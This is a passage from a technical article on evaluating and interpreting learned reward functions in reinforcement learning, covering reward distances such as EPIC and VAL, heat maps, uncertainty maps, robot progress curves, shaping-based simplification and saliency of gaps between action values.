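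Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns an agent could achieve. Rewards can be huge even when every policy earns nearly the same return, and in that case a small distance does not rule out losing a large share of the achievable return. EPIC also has no lower bound, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

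### How well they predict trained agents

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from artificial data, trained new agents on each, and measured the agents' returns under the true reward. They then repeated the training in a maze with the wall in a different place. The distances below use transitions from an agent that acts at random:

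| Reward function | EPIC distance to the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

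The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones even in the changed maze. Four functions are too few to show more than that, and the true reward did worse than the preference-based one in the changed maze. The agents that learned alongside the two bad rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. The state-only reward's failure is surprising because Fu and colleagues had found that this kind of reward transferred well in the same type of maze.

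Wulfe and colleagues found a case where EPIC ranks two learned rewards in the wrong order. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182). But agents trained on the preference reward had a return of 33, compared with 82 for those trained on the label reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels, but this small difference doesn't reflect how much worse the agents trained on the preference reward performed.

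In the other task, steering between bouncing balls, agents trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6, while agents trained on a shaped version had a return of 12.0. The distance between the two rewards is zero, and they have the same optimal policies, but shaping made the task easier to learn. A distance that ignores shaping cannot predict this effect.

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments of 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. When all three distances measured length the same way, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Adding up absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The way of measuring length can matter more than the canonical form, since one version of EPIC that used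 the largest single difference had a correlation of only 0.052. VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations they compared.

The reward functions in that test were random tables with known values, so they had none of the errors a neural network makes on unfamiliar inputs. In the robot-arm task, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate state values from samples, the distances were much less exact. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but a fixed threshold on these numbers couldn't be used to decide whether a reward is good enough.

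### Which transitions to compare on

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show how much the coverage distribution matters. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on it had a return of −30.4. Mirage's EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a randomly acting agent, lower than that of any learned reward in the table, and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert. Only a mixture of the two policies got around the wall and strayed far enough to find the spot, which raised the distance to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, and they note that any black-box test has the same weakness.

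Broad coverage is hard to get. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a grid of 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. In a simulation with eight states, they gave every transition a reward of 1 plus random shaping, so the canonical form should always be 0. EPIC returned 0 when the sample included every transition. When a third of the transitions were missing, its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.84, which rose to 7.36 when 77% were missing.

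Nyanhongo and colleagues propose another canonical form, SRRD, which adds further averages over the observed transitions so that the potentials cancel even when the data is less complete. They object to VAL because estimating state values can take as much computation as training a policy, a step these distances were meant to avoid. The objection is fair for large environments, but VAL needs the values of only one fixed policy, so one set of rollouts is enough for every reward function.

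DARD has its own coverage problem. If a robot moves only a tiny distance at each step and the reward changes smoothly, nearby transitions all have almost the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found that subtracting one from another leaves mostly noise.

### The need for a second reward

Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true reward requires knowing the true reward. Researchers who build benchmarks usually know it, but people who learn a reward from human judgments usually do not. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend these distances for datasets that contain true rewards.

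Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to train a stand-in reward on a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can check the 0.05 figure without access to the true reward. The other is to group models trained with different methods or data and trust the larger groups more. This helps only if the models do not share mistakes. A canonical form is still useful without a second reward, because a person can read VAL's advantages for a single model and judge whether they make sense.

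Some researchers skip canonical forms and compare how two rewards rank whole trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this because training policies in its environments takes too many resources, but its method also needs a true reward. Shaping can change these rankings unless the trajectories start in the same state, because it changes each return by the potential of the starting state. Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards when they correlated returns from different starting states.

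### Close rewards that train bad agents

A low average error on the data does not guarantee a good agent. Suppose an engineer checks a reward model on 1,000 recorded episodes from the junction, in 999 of which the agent turned right. If the model gives −10 instead of 10 at G, it is wrong on one of the 2,000 transitions, so its average error is only 0.01. An agent trained on it will always turn right and get 1 instead of 9.

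McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem in HalfCheetah, a standard running task. They learned rewards from simulated preferences while training an agent on those rewards, then froze each reward and trained new agents from scratch. Giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse. McKinney and colleagues think this happened because a skilled agent produces mostly high-scoring clips, so the reward model learns little about a beginner's clumsy behaviour.

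McKinney and colleagues also tested a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left that room, and a single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high scores to places outside it. Some new agents ended up with almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one, because averaging lowered the spurious scores. Their environments were simple, and they caution that averaging may not work as well at a larger scale.

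More recent evidence is less favourable to EPIC as a predictor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which language models write reward functions as code and revise them after seeing how the trained robots behave. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the functions from most of these systems had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random functions. Within each task, though, a smaller distance did not go with a better score. The pooled rank correlation was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on a set of movement tasks, and correlations on single tasks reached 0.4 in either direction. Revision also did not generally bring the functions closer to the benchmark's reward.

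This is consistent with the maze results, because EPIC still separated reasonable functions from random ones. The study included few very bad functions, and it measured the distance on transitions from a competent policy, the kind of narrow coverage that failed to expose Mirage. The benchmark's reward is also a questionable standard on some tasks. On two humanoid tasks, scripted robots earned high scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

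For language models, the usual measure of agreement is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher, but this can also be a poor guide. In one group of eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the chatbots trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best chatbot. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that accuracy alone did not indicate how much the true reward rose during training. The variance of the scores across the starting model's own responses was a better indicator, and combining variance with accuracy worked best. Distances that divide out the scale of a reward lose part of the information about this variance.

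Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how a less accurate reward can train a better model. In the simplest case they analyse, training raises the score that determines a response's probability at a rate equal to

(probability of the response) × (its advantage)

Suppose a model gives a poor response 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The rate for each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one. Training therefore favours the mediocre response about twelve times as strongly at first, and can stall there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, only the excellent one gains. Shang and colleagues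 used this analysis to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a critical point and then makes it worse. The same reward function, at a fixed distance from the true reward, can therefore produce a good or bad agent depending on when training stops.

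The most direct test is still to train an agent on the frozen reward, provided one can tell a bad reward from a failure of training. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for robots whose reward models score images. Each comparison includes a control run that has the same starting policy, training method and budget, but uses the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. If the control run succeeds and the other fails, the learned reward is the likely cause. The simulator also records joint positions and contacts, which the reward models do not receive, so an evaluator can tell whether the robot failed outright or handled the wrong object.

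## Plotting reward over state variables

A distance between two reward functions does not show where they differ, and people who have only one learned reward function usually plot it instead. Most of these plots show the reward's level at different values of the state variables, but shaping can change that level almost arbitrarily without changing the optimal policy.

### The usual displays

| Display | How to make it | What it leaves out |
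|---|---|---|
| Grid heat map | Colour each square by its reward, often averaged over the actions | Differences between actions, if the map averages them |
| Curve over one variable | Change one variable and hold the others at fixed values | States where the other variables differ |
| Averaged curve | Set one variable to the same value in every recorded state, average the scores, and repeat for other values | Effects that cancel in the average |
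| Weights of a linear reward | Fit r(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and draw the weights as bars | Actions, and any effect that is not a straight line |
| Reward over time | Score each step of a recorded episode | Every action the agent did not take |

A heat map can also show the reward for each action separately. Jenner and Gleave divided each square of a 10-by-10 grid into a central circle, which shows the reward for staying, and four triangles, which show the rewards for leaving in each direction. The map shows all roughly 500 rewards at once, but few tasks are small enough to plot this way.

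Statisticians call the averaged curve a partial dependence plot. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines it as

f̄(x) = E[f(x, X)]

where f is the model, x is the value of the plotted variable, and the average is over the values X that the other variables take in the data. Drawing a separate curve for each recorded state gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a partial dependence plot can clearly explain only two variables at a time.

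*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) suggests that weights work best when a reward has a few features that people understand. For other rewards, demonstrating actions may be better.

### A blank map at the junction

A map of average rewards can be completely blank even when the agent has an important choice to make. With potentials of 5 at J and 10 at G, the shaped rewards at the junction are 4 for left, −4 for right and 0 for the only moves at G and D. The average is 0 in all three states, so they all get the same colour, although turning left is worth 8 more than turning right. The table compares this map with three others, all with γ = 0.9:

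| Reward function | Average at J | Average at G | Average at D | Value gap at J, left − right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Shaped, with Φ(J) = 5, Φ(G) = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Shaped, with Φ(G) = −100 | −44.5 | 110 | 0 | 8 |
| Offset of −20 at G | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The first three functions have the same optimal policy, but their maps look nothing alike. The original and the version with the offset have the same colour at J, even though an agent trained on one turns left there and an agent trained on the other turns right.

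A map of the average reward in each state can be blank for any task. If the potential is the state value of an agent that picks actions at random, shaping turns the rewards into that agent's advantages, which average to zero in every state. Plotting the highest reward in each state has the same problem, because a model that has learned optimal advantages gives the best action a reward of 0 in every state.

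Averaging can also hide the variable that a decision depends on. In a one-step example from *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the state has two variables, S₁ and S₂, and the agent picks a number a. All three lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is

R = 100 × S₂ + a × S₁

The best action is 1 if S₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative, whatever the value of S₂. Averaging the reward over the actions leaves only 100 × S₂, so a partial dependence plot shows a steep line for S₂ and a flat line for S₁.

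Drawing a separate map for each action helps only a little. The reward for a = 1 runs from −101 to 101, so on a scale with 256 colours each colour covers about 0.8. Moving S₁ across its full range changes the colour by two or three shades. Subtracting the reward for a = −1 from the reward for a = 1 leaves 2 × S₁, because the S₂ term is the same for both actions and cancels.

### Ventilating an average patient

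In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) learned two rewards from the same hospital data, one that depends on the action and one that doesn't. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and included each patient's daily condition and treatment. In one version of the task, the action is whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In another, it also includes whether to give antibiotics, which makes four possible actions.

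The records contain no rewards, so Chan and van der Schaar inferred them from the clinicians' choices. Their method, AVRIL, trains one neural network to estimate a mean and a variance for each reward and another to estimate action values. It penalises disagreement between the two. They could not test policies on patients, so they measured how often each policy matched clinicians' decisions in held-out records. AVRIL was the most accurate of the methods they compared. A new policy trained on the learned reward did almost as well, so the reward contains much of the information needed to predict the clinicians' choices.

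One of their graphs plots the learned reward for ventilating and for not ventilating against blood-oxygen level, for a patient who is otherwise average. As oxygen drops below average, the reward for ventilating becomes much higher. The distance between the two curves at any oxygen level is the difference in reward between the two actions in the same state, so a per-state offset cannot affect it.

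The other graph shows a reward that depends only on the state and is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, with the largest weight on blood pressure. Chan and van der Schaar call this graph simpler and perhaps more useful. It shows which measurements most affect the model's rating of a patient's condition, but the reward is the same whether or not the clinician ventilates the patient. To find out which treatment leads to more reward, one would have to know how each treatment changes the measurements over the following days and then compute action values.

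Another limit of linear weights is that their size depends on the units. A weight per millimetre of mercury is a tenth of the weight per centimetre. A linear reward must also either always rise or always fall as blood pressure increases, although both very high and very low pressure are dangerous.

Some reward functions for intensive care include the treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes one by Chao Yu and colleagues (2019) that adds up separate terms for vital signs, being on the ventilator and being off it. The resulting policy agreed with clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time. Saulières describes a reward by Bica and colleagues (2021) that weights potential outcomes, meaning changes in a state's features. Such weights can help explain a choice between treatments, but this approach still assumes that the reward is linear.

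The blood-oxygen curves need careful reading as well:

- They describe one artificial patient. "Average" means average for intensive care, where most people are very ill, and there may be no real patient with average values for everything. The gap could be smaller or even reversed for someone with chronic lung disease.
- They show immediate rewards, but ventilation also affects the following days. Chan and van der Schaar note that when a reward depends on the action, some information about later consequences leaks into it, so the gap may be partly a long-run value.
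- Daily records may not show whether a patient's oxygen fell before or after ventilation began.
- The reward explains what clinicians did. If they ventilated some patients too late, the learned reward would reflect that habit.

### Too many variables and impossible states

A heat map shows two state variables, but most tasks have more. LunarLander, a standard spacecraft-landing task, has four actions and eight state variables, which form 28 pairs. If a reader tries just a low and a high value for each of the other six variables, every pair needs 64 maps, or 1,792 maps in total for each action.

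Many of those maps would show states that never occur. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) gives the example of a partial dependence plot for height. To calculate its value at 1.80 m, one sets everybody's height to 1.80 m, including people who weigh 10 kg. Similarly, if one plots reward as blood oxygen falls and holds breathing and heart rate at their averages, the curve may describe a patient no hospital has seen. The network still returns a score for such a patient, but no data support it.

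A partial dependence plot can also hide opposite effects, because they cancel in the average. Suppose the reward for ventilating rises as oxygen falls for half the patients and drops by the same amount for the other half. The partial dependence plot is flat, while an ICE plot shows two sets of lines that cross. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) counts this as a considerable advantage of ICE plots. However, ICE plots still use the same impossible combinations of values.

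Accumulated local effects (ALE) are a partial remedy for such combinations. The method divides a variable's range into small intervals. For each interval, it takes only the recorded states that fall inside, moves the variable from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in the score. The ALE curve is the running sum of these averages, shifted so that its mean is zero. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes ALE as a robust alternative when variables are correlated. But ALE does not remove per-state offsets. In the example with 100 × S₂, the ALE curve for S₂ would still be a steep line, even though S₂ has no effect on the best action.

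### Colour scales

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) illustrates how much a reward plot depends on its colour scale. In one of its block-stacking tasks, the reward is 20 × exp(−d²) if the tower stays up and 2 × exp(−d²) − 2 if it falls, where d is the horizontal distance from the best position. The paper plots this function three times, using raw values, a symmetric logarithm and a log normalisation.

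On the raw scale, penalties lie between −2 and 0 and positive rewards between 0 and 20, so the penalties take up only 9% of the colour range. A common form of the symmetric logarithm, sign(x) × log(1 + |x|), raises their share to 27%. This makes small values easier to see but distorts the differences between values, since a step from 0 to 1 changes the colour about 14 times as much as a step from 19 to 20.

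Giving each map its own scale causes a different problem. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from each of several types of feedback and rescaled them separately before colouring the maps. They point out that this does not affect the optimal policy. But a reward function that varies by 0.01 across the grid gets the same range of colours as one that varies by 10, so a map of pure noise can appear to show a clear goal.

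### Regions without data

A heat map colours every square, even those the data contain no information about. Bayesian methods can show which squares these are. They start with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called the prior, and update it with the data to get a posterior. One can then plot the posterior mean and standard deviation of the reward for each state.

Chan and van der Schaar did this for a small grid world. Their map of standard deviations showed high uncertainty wherever the expert had rarely been and low uncertainty where it had been often.

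Baur and colleagues drew such maps for a 10-by-10 grid, using colour for the mean and larger squares for lower variance. They simulated all the feedback and learned one reward from 2 demonstrations, one from 256 comparisons, one from 128 ratings and one from all three combined. The demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large areas undetermined. The comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high rewards for squares that the agent often passed through on its way elsewhere. The ratings located the goal but gave little information about its surroundings.

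Baur and colleagues found that the combined feedback could reproduce the true reward closely, but their measurements, which used different amounts of feedback, show a weaker match. In three grid worlds, agents trained on the combined reward scored 95 to 100, where 100 is roughly optimal, even though the EPIC distances to the true reward were between 0.38 and 0.52, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.71 down to 0.46. A reward can therefore train a good agent and still give a misleading picture, even after EPIC has removed the effects of shaping. The rewards in these grids depended only on the state, so the maps show no reward gap.

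An uncertainty map can be wrong too. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations for each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. AVRIL's intervals contained it in 52%, compared with 90% for the paper's own method, QVIRL, and 89% for a slower sampling method used as the reference.

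In five squares of a nine-square grid, AVRIL gave a standard deviation below 0.2, while the reference method gave values between 40 and 64. AVRIL's result depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the rewards must match the action values. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost all the standard deviations close to zero, and lowering it to 0.1 made the posterior almost the same as the prior. These tests used grid worlds, and Bajgar and colleagues modified AVRIL to use known dynamics, so the hospital results may differ. Baur and colleagues built their method on AVRIL, so their variance maps may also understate uncertainty.

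Uncertainty can reverse a comparison between actions. In another grid by Bajgar and colleagues, the agent knows every reward except the one on a shortcut to the goal, and one demonstration is not enough to tell whether the shortcut is safe. With the posterior mean, the action value is 8.0 for the shortcut and 5.2 for going around. With the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

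Separate standard deviations can also make a gap look less certain than it is. Bajgar and colleagues note that adding a constant to all action values does not change the probability of the demonstrations. The data may therefore determine the gap between two action values well but their shared level poorly. If each value has a standard deviation of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the gap is

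√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.99 × 10 × 10) ≈ 1.4

It is therefore better to draw many reward functions from the posterior, calculate the gap in each one, and plot the spread of the gaps.

### Reward over time

Researchers who train robots often plot a learned reward over time next to video frames. *Robometer* (2026) uses the shape of the curve to detect failures. A sharp fall can mean the robot has dropped something, and a plateau can mean it is stuck. If the curve stays low while the robot moves smoothly, the robot may be doing the wrong task.

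Recent tests found many errors in such curves. In *SARM2* (2026), the scores from Robometer and another general model came close to 1 long before the robot finished the task. A version of Robometer fine-tuned for the tasks did better, but its scores still drifted on longer tasks.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes an episode in which a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket. The correct progress score fell back to zero, but the scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept rising, and Opus 5.5 ended at full progress. In another episode, a robot failed three times before it got two flowers to stay in a vase, and two of the specialised reward models gave higher scores after every failure. Most models also gave a robot less credit for putting a bottle opener in a drawer when the camera angle hid the inside of the drawer.

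Two accurate curves can differ because some models estimate how much of the task is complete and others estimate the chance of eventual success. For example, a robot that has carried a bowl almost to a plate but is losing its grip has made a lot of progress but has a low chance of success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the chance of success.

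If the curve shows the chance of success under the robot's own policy, it is a state value. A drop then means the action was worse than the policy's average choice or the robot was unlucky. The curve does not show how another action would have turned out. Finding out requires returning the robot to the same state and trying the other action.

### Choosing the version that is easiest to see

Jenner and Gleave (2022) take advantage of the fact that many reward functions are equivalent. If shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, it can also make a complicated one look simple. Their method searches for the potential Φ that minimises

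cost(r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

and then plots the resulting reward instead of the original. The potential is a table in small tasks and usually a neural network in larger ones. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost. The sparsity cost is the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|), and it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost applies the same two functions to the difference between the rewards of consecutive steps, so it favours rewards that change slowly over time. They recommend showing the user the best version for each cost, because a reward can be easy to understand for different reasons.

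The junction is small enough to work this out by hand. The table gives total costs, with all four moves counting equally:

| Version | Left at J | Right at J | Move at G | Move at D | Sparsity cost (log) | Smoothness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Shaped, with Φ(J) = 5, Φ(G) = 10 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 3.22 | 8 |
| Sparsest | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 8 |
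| Smoothest | 4.21 | 0 | 4.21 | 0 | 3.30 | 0 |

All four versions have a value gap of 8 at J. In the sparsest version, the only nonzero reward is the 8 for going left. A version with −8 for right and 0 everywhere else is just as sparse, so the choice between showing a reward for left and a punishment for right is arbitrary. The sparsest version also moves the reward away from G, so a reader might conclude that the left turn is the goal. The reward is less likely to move in a large grid with many routes to the goal, because one reward at the goal is sparser than a reward on every route.

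In Jenner and Gleave's grid worlds, the true reward was either 1 on a goal square or a set of rewards along a diagonal path. They disguised it with random potentials and potentials based on the distance to the goal. Their method turned each disguised reward back into something close to the original picture.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Those learned from simulated comparisons stayed noisy, although the goal tended to be more visible. Those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true rewards, and shaping could not remove the difference.

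Jenner and Gleave also tested their method on mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The task has infinitely many possible transitions, so they plotted reward over time during five expert episodes. They trained one reward model on comparisons based on the true reward and another on comparisons based on a shaped version, since people making comparisons may already give credit for progress. The method made both models' reward curves much simpler, especially the second model's, but noise remained.

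To find out where the noise came from, they applied the method to shaped copies of the true reward, with no learning involved. For two simple potentials, it recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. The remaining noise in the learned rewards was therefore probably real error, which the plots should show. However, the mountain-car plots cover only states that the expert visited, so they would not show a serious error elsewhere.

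Jenner and Gleave also warn that an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the plotted version, because shaping affects how easily an agent learns.

How easy a reward function is to read also depends on what the reader wants to know. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls a reward shaped with the optimal state value less interpretable, because almost every action gets a nonzero reward. But those rewards are the optimal advantages, so a reader can find the best action in any state by looking for the highest reward. A sparse reward makes the goal easy to find, but working out the best action from it requires planning.

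### Plotting gaps instead of levels

The simplest change is to choose two actions and colour each state by the difference in their action values. At junction J, left minus right is 8 for the original reward and every shaped version, and −10 for the version with an offset at G. The blood-oxygen graph would show the value of ventilating minus the value of not ventilating. A better version would have one line for each of many real patients, drawn only over oxygen levels that occur in similar patients.

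A gap of zero means the model rewards both actions equally, so zero should get a neutral colour, with one colour for positive gaps and another for negative ones. Maps of different reward models should share the same colour limits, once the models are on a common scale. Fading the states where the models disagree about the gap keeps readers from mistaking noise for a finding.

If there are many actions, one can plot the gaps used to find critical states, which are the differences in value between the best action and either the average or the worst one. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists both gaps but has no action values to compute them from, so it instead measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. All of these measures are unsigned, so they don't show which action is best. At the junction J, the best-minus-worst gap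 is 8 for the original reward and 10 with the offset, so J looks almost the same on both maps even though the best turn is different. Adding an arrow for the best action makes that difference visible.

Readers may also need other explanations alongside gap plots. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) proposes showing the outcome of the agent's chosen action next to that of an alternative. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested bars that show how much reward of each type an agent expects. Of their 124 participants, only those who saw the bars together with saliency maps, which highlight what the agent focuses on, understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

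Even a perfect gap map doesn't show where the agent is heading. The gap at G is zero because only one move is available there, even though G is the agent's goal. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly found that the largest gaps in Pac-Man were in states right next to food or close to a ghost, and noted that such states are not necessarily good ones to aim for.

Small gaps can also matter more than their colour suggests. An action value measures the return if the agent acts well afterwards, so it does not include the loss from repeating a mistake. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that small differences can add up over time. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose action is 0.1 worse than the best one at every step loses 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 in total, even though the map would show no gap larger than 0.1.

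## Finding what makes one action score higher

A gap of 8 between two actions' scores shows how strongly a reward function favours one of them, but not why. Explaining the gap requires finding which features of the situation it depends on. The usual tool is a saliency map, a picture of the input in which brighter regions affect the model's output more. But most saliency maps explain the output for a single input, and that output also reflects whatever raises or lowers the scores of all actions together.

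### Saliency maps of a learned reward

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied tools of this kind to learned reward functions, as far as they knew for the first time. They used three methods:

- A gradient map shows how much the reward changes per unit of change in each pixel. It is quick to compute but only describes very small changes.
- An occlusion map comes from blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes. It works better for large images, where a feature is a whole patch of pixels.
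- A hand-made input is an image that researchers construct to test a particular guess about the model.

They trained their reward models on the true rewards of transitions from an expert agent's play, so human mistakes could not have caused any errors they found.

One task was a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The reward model received a picture from before each move and one from after it. An agent that reaches the goal covers it up, so the correct rule needs the earlier picture to know where the goal was. But the gradients were large almost only for the later picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model just checked whether a goal was visible after the move and gave 1 if it was not. They tested the guess with hand-made transitions:

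| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

The model had in effect learned a penalty for visible goals. The researchers then built a grid that always has goals in both corners. In this grid, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Agents trained on this learned reward still had almost the same true returns as agents trained on the true reward in both grids.

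The other tasks were Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, blurring the ball changed the learned reward most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, blurring the score display had the largest effect. The display in Seaquest changes in the same frame as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting that the digits changed, without being able to read them. This doesn't work in Breakout because its display updates one step too late.

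Michaud and colleagues then removed the display from both games. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They also trained agents on each reward, with and without the display:

| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
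| Seaquest | Shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true ones, so the near-equal returns in the grid do not carry over to Atari. The saliency maps did not predict the effect of removing the display. Without it, the return of agents trained on the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest, where the model lost its main input, and by 37% in Breakout, where the model's output did not change. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the reward models did not cause all of the loss. The table has only one figure for each condition, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

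### Sensitivity of the level and of the choice

The two-goal grid shows why a saliency map can be correct and still mislead. Adding the second goal lowered the reward for reaching a goal from 1 to about 0, and the reward for other moves from 0 to slightly below 0. The map correctly showed that the output was sensitive to visible goals, but reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, so the choice of where to go hardly changed. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods treat all changes in output as equally important, even though a large change may leave the best policy unchanged and a tiny one, such as swapping the rewards of the two best states, may alter it.

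A gradient of the difference between two actions' scores avoids much of this problem. Let x be one feature of the state, such as the brightness of a pixel or the distance to an obstacle. The action value is the state value plus the advantage, so its derivative has two parts:

∂Q(s,a)/∂x = ∂V(s)/∂x + ∂A(s,a)/∂x

Subtracting the same expression for action b gives

∂[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]/∂x = ∂A(s,a)/∂x − ∂A(s,b)/∂x

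The derivative of V(s) cancels because it is the same for both actions. The derivative of shaping cancels for the same reason, as does the derivative of a per-state offset in a one-step choice. A constant scale does not cancel, but it multiplies every feature's derivative by the same number, so their order does not change.

The gradient of the difference in immediate rewards can still contain the derivative of γΦ(s′), so in a task with several steps it may highlight features that affect only the shaping term.

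Subtraction changes which variable looks more important in the earlier example, where the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁. For a = 1, the derivative is 100 for S₂ and 1 for S₁, so an ordinary gradient map would show S₂ as a hundred times more important. The difference between the rewards for a = 1 and a = −1 is 2 × S₁, so its derivative is 0 for S₂ and 2 for S₁. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* compares two importance measures on this example. S₂ is more important under the measure based on action values, while S₁, the only variable the best action depends on, is more important under the measure based on the chosen action.

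How much a derivative matters also depends on the size of the gap. If a scores 8 higher than b and the derivative of the gap is −0.1 per unit of x, x would have to rise by about 80 units before b scored higher. If the gap is 0.2, a rise of about 2 units is enough. These are rough estimates, because the derivative may change as x rises.

With more than two actions, it helps to split a feature's effect into a shared part and a contrastive part. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to separate a model's errors about the general outcome from its errors about the differences between actions. The same algebra works for edits. Suppose changing a feature alters the score of action a by δₐ, and the average change over K actions is δ̄. Then

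Σ δₐ² = K × δ̄² + Σ (δₐ − δ̄)²

The first term on the right is the effect on the level, and the second is the effect on the comparison. In a board game position with four legal moves, if removing one piece lowers the value of every move by 9, the total is 324, all of it in the first term. If removing another piece lowers one move by 5 and the other three by 1, the total is 28, with 12 of it in the second term. A map of the total would highlight the first piece, even though only the second affects how the moves compare.

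### Maps of the choice in chess

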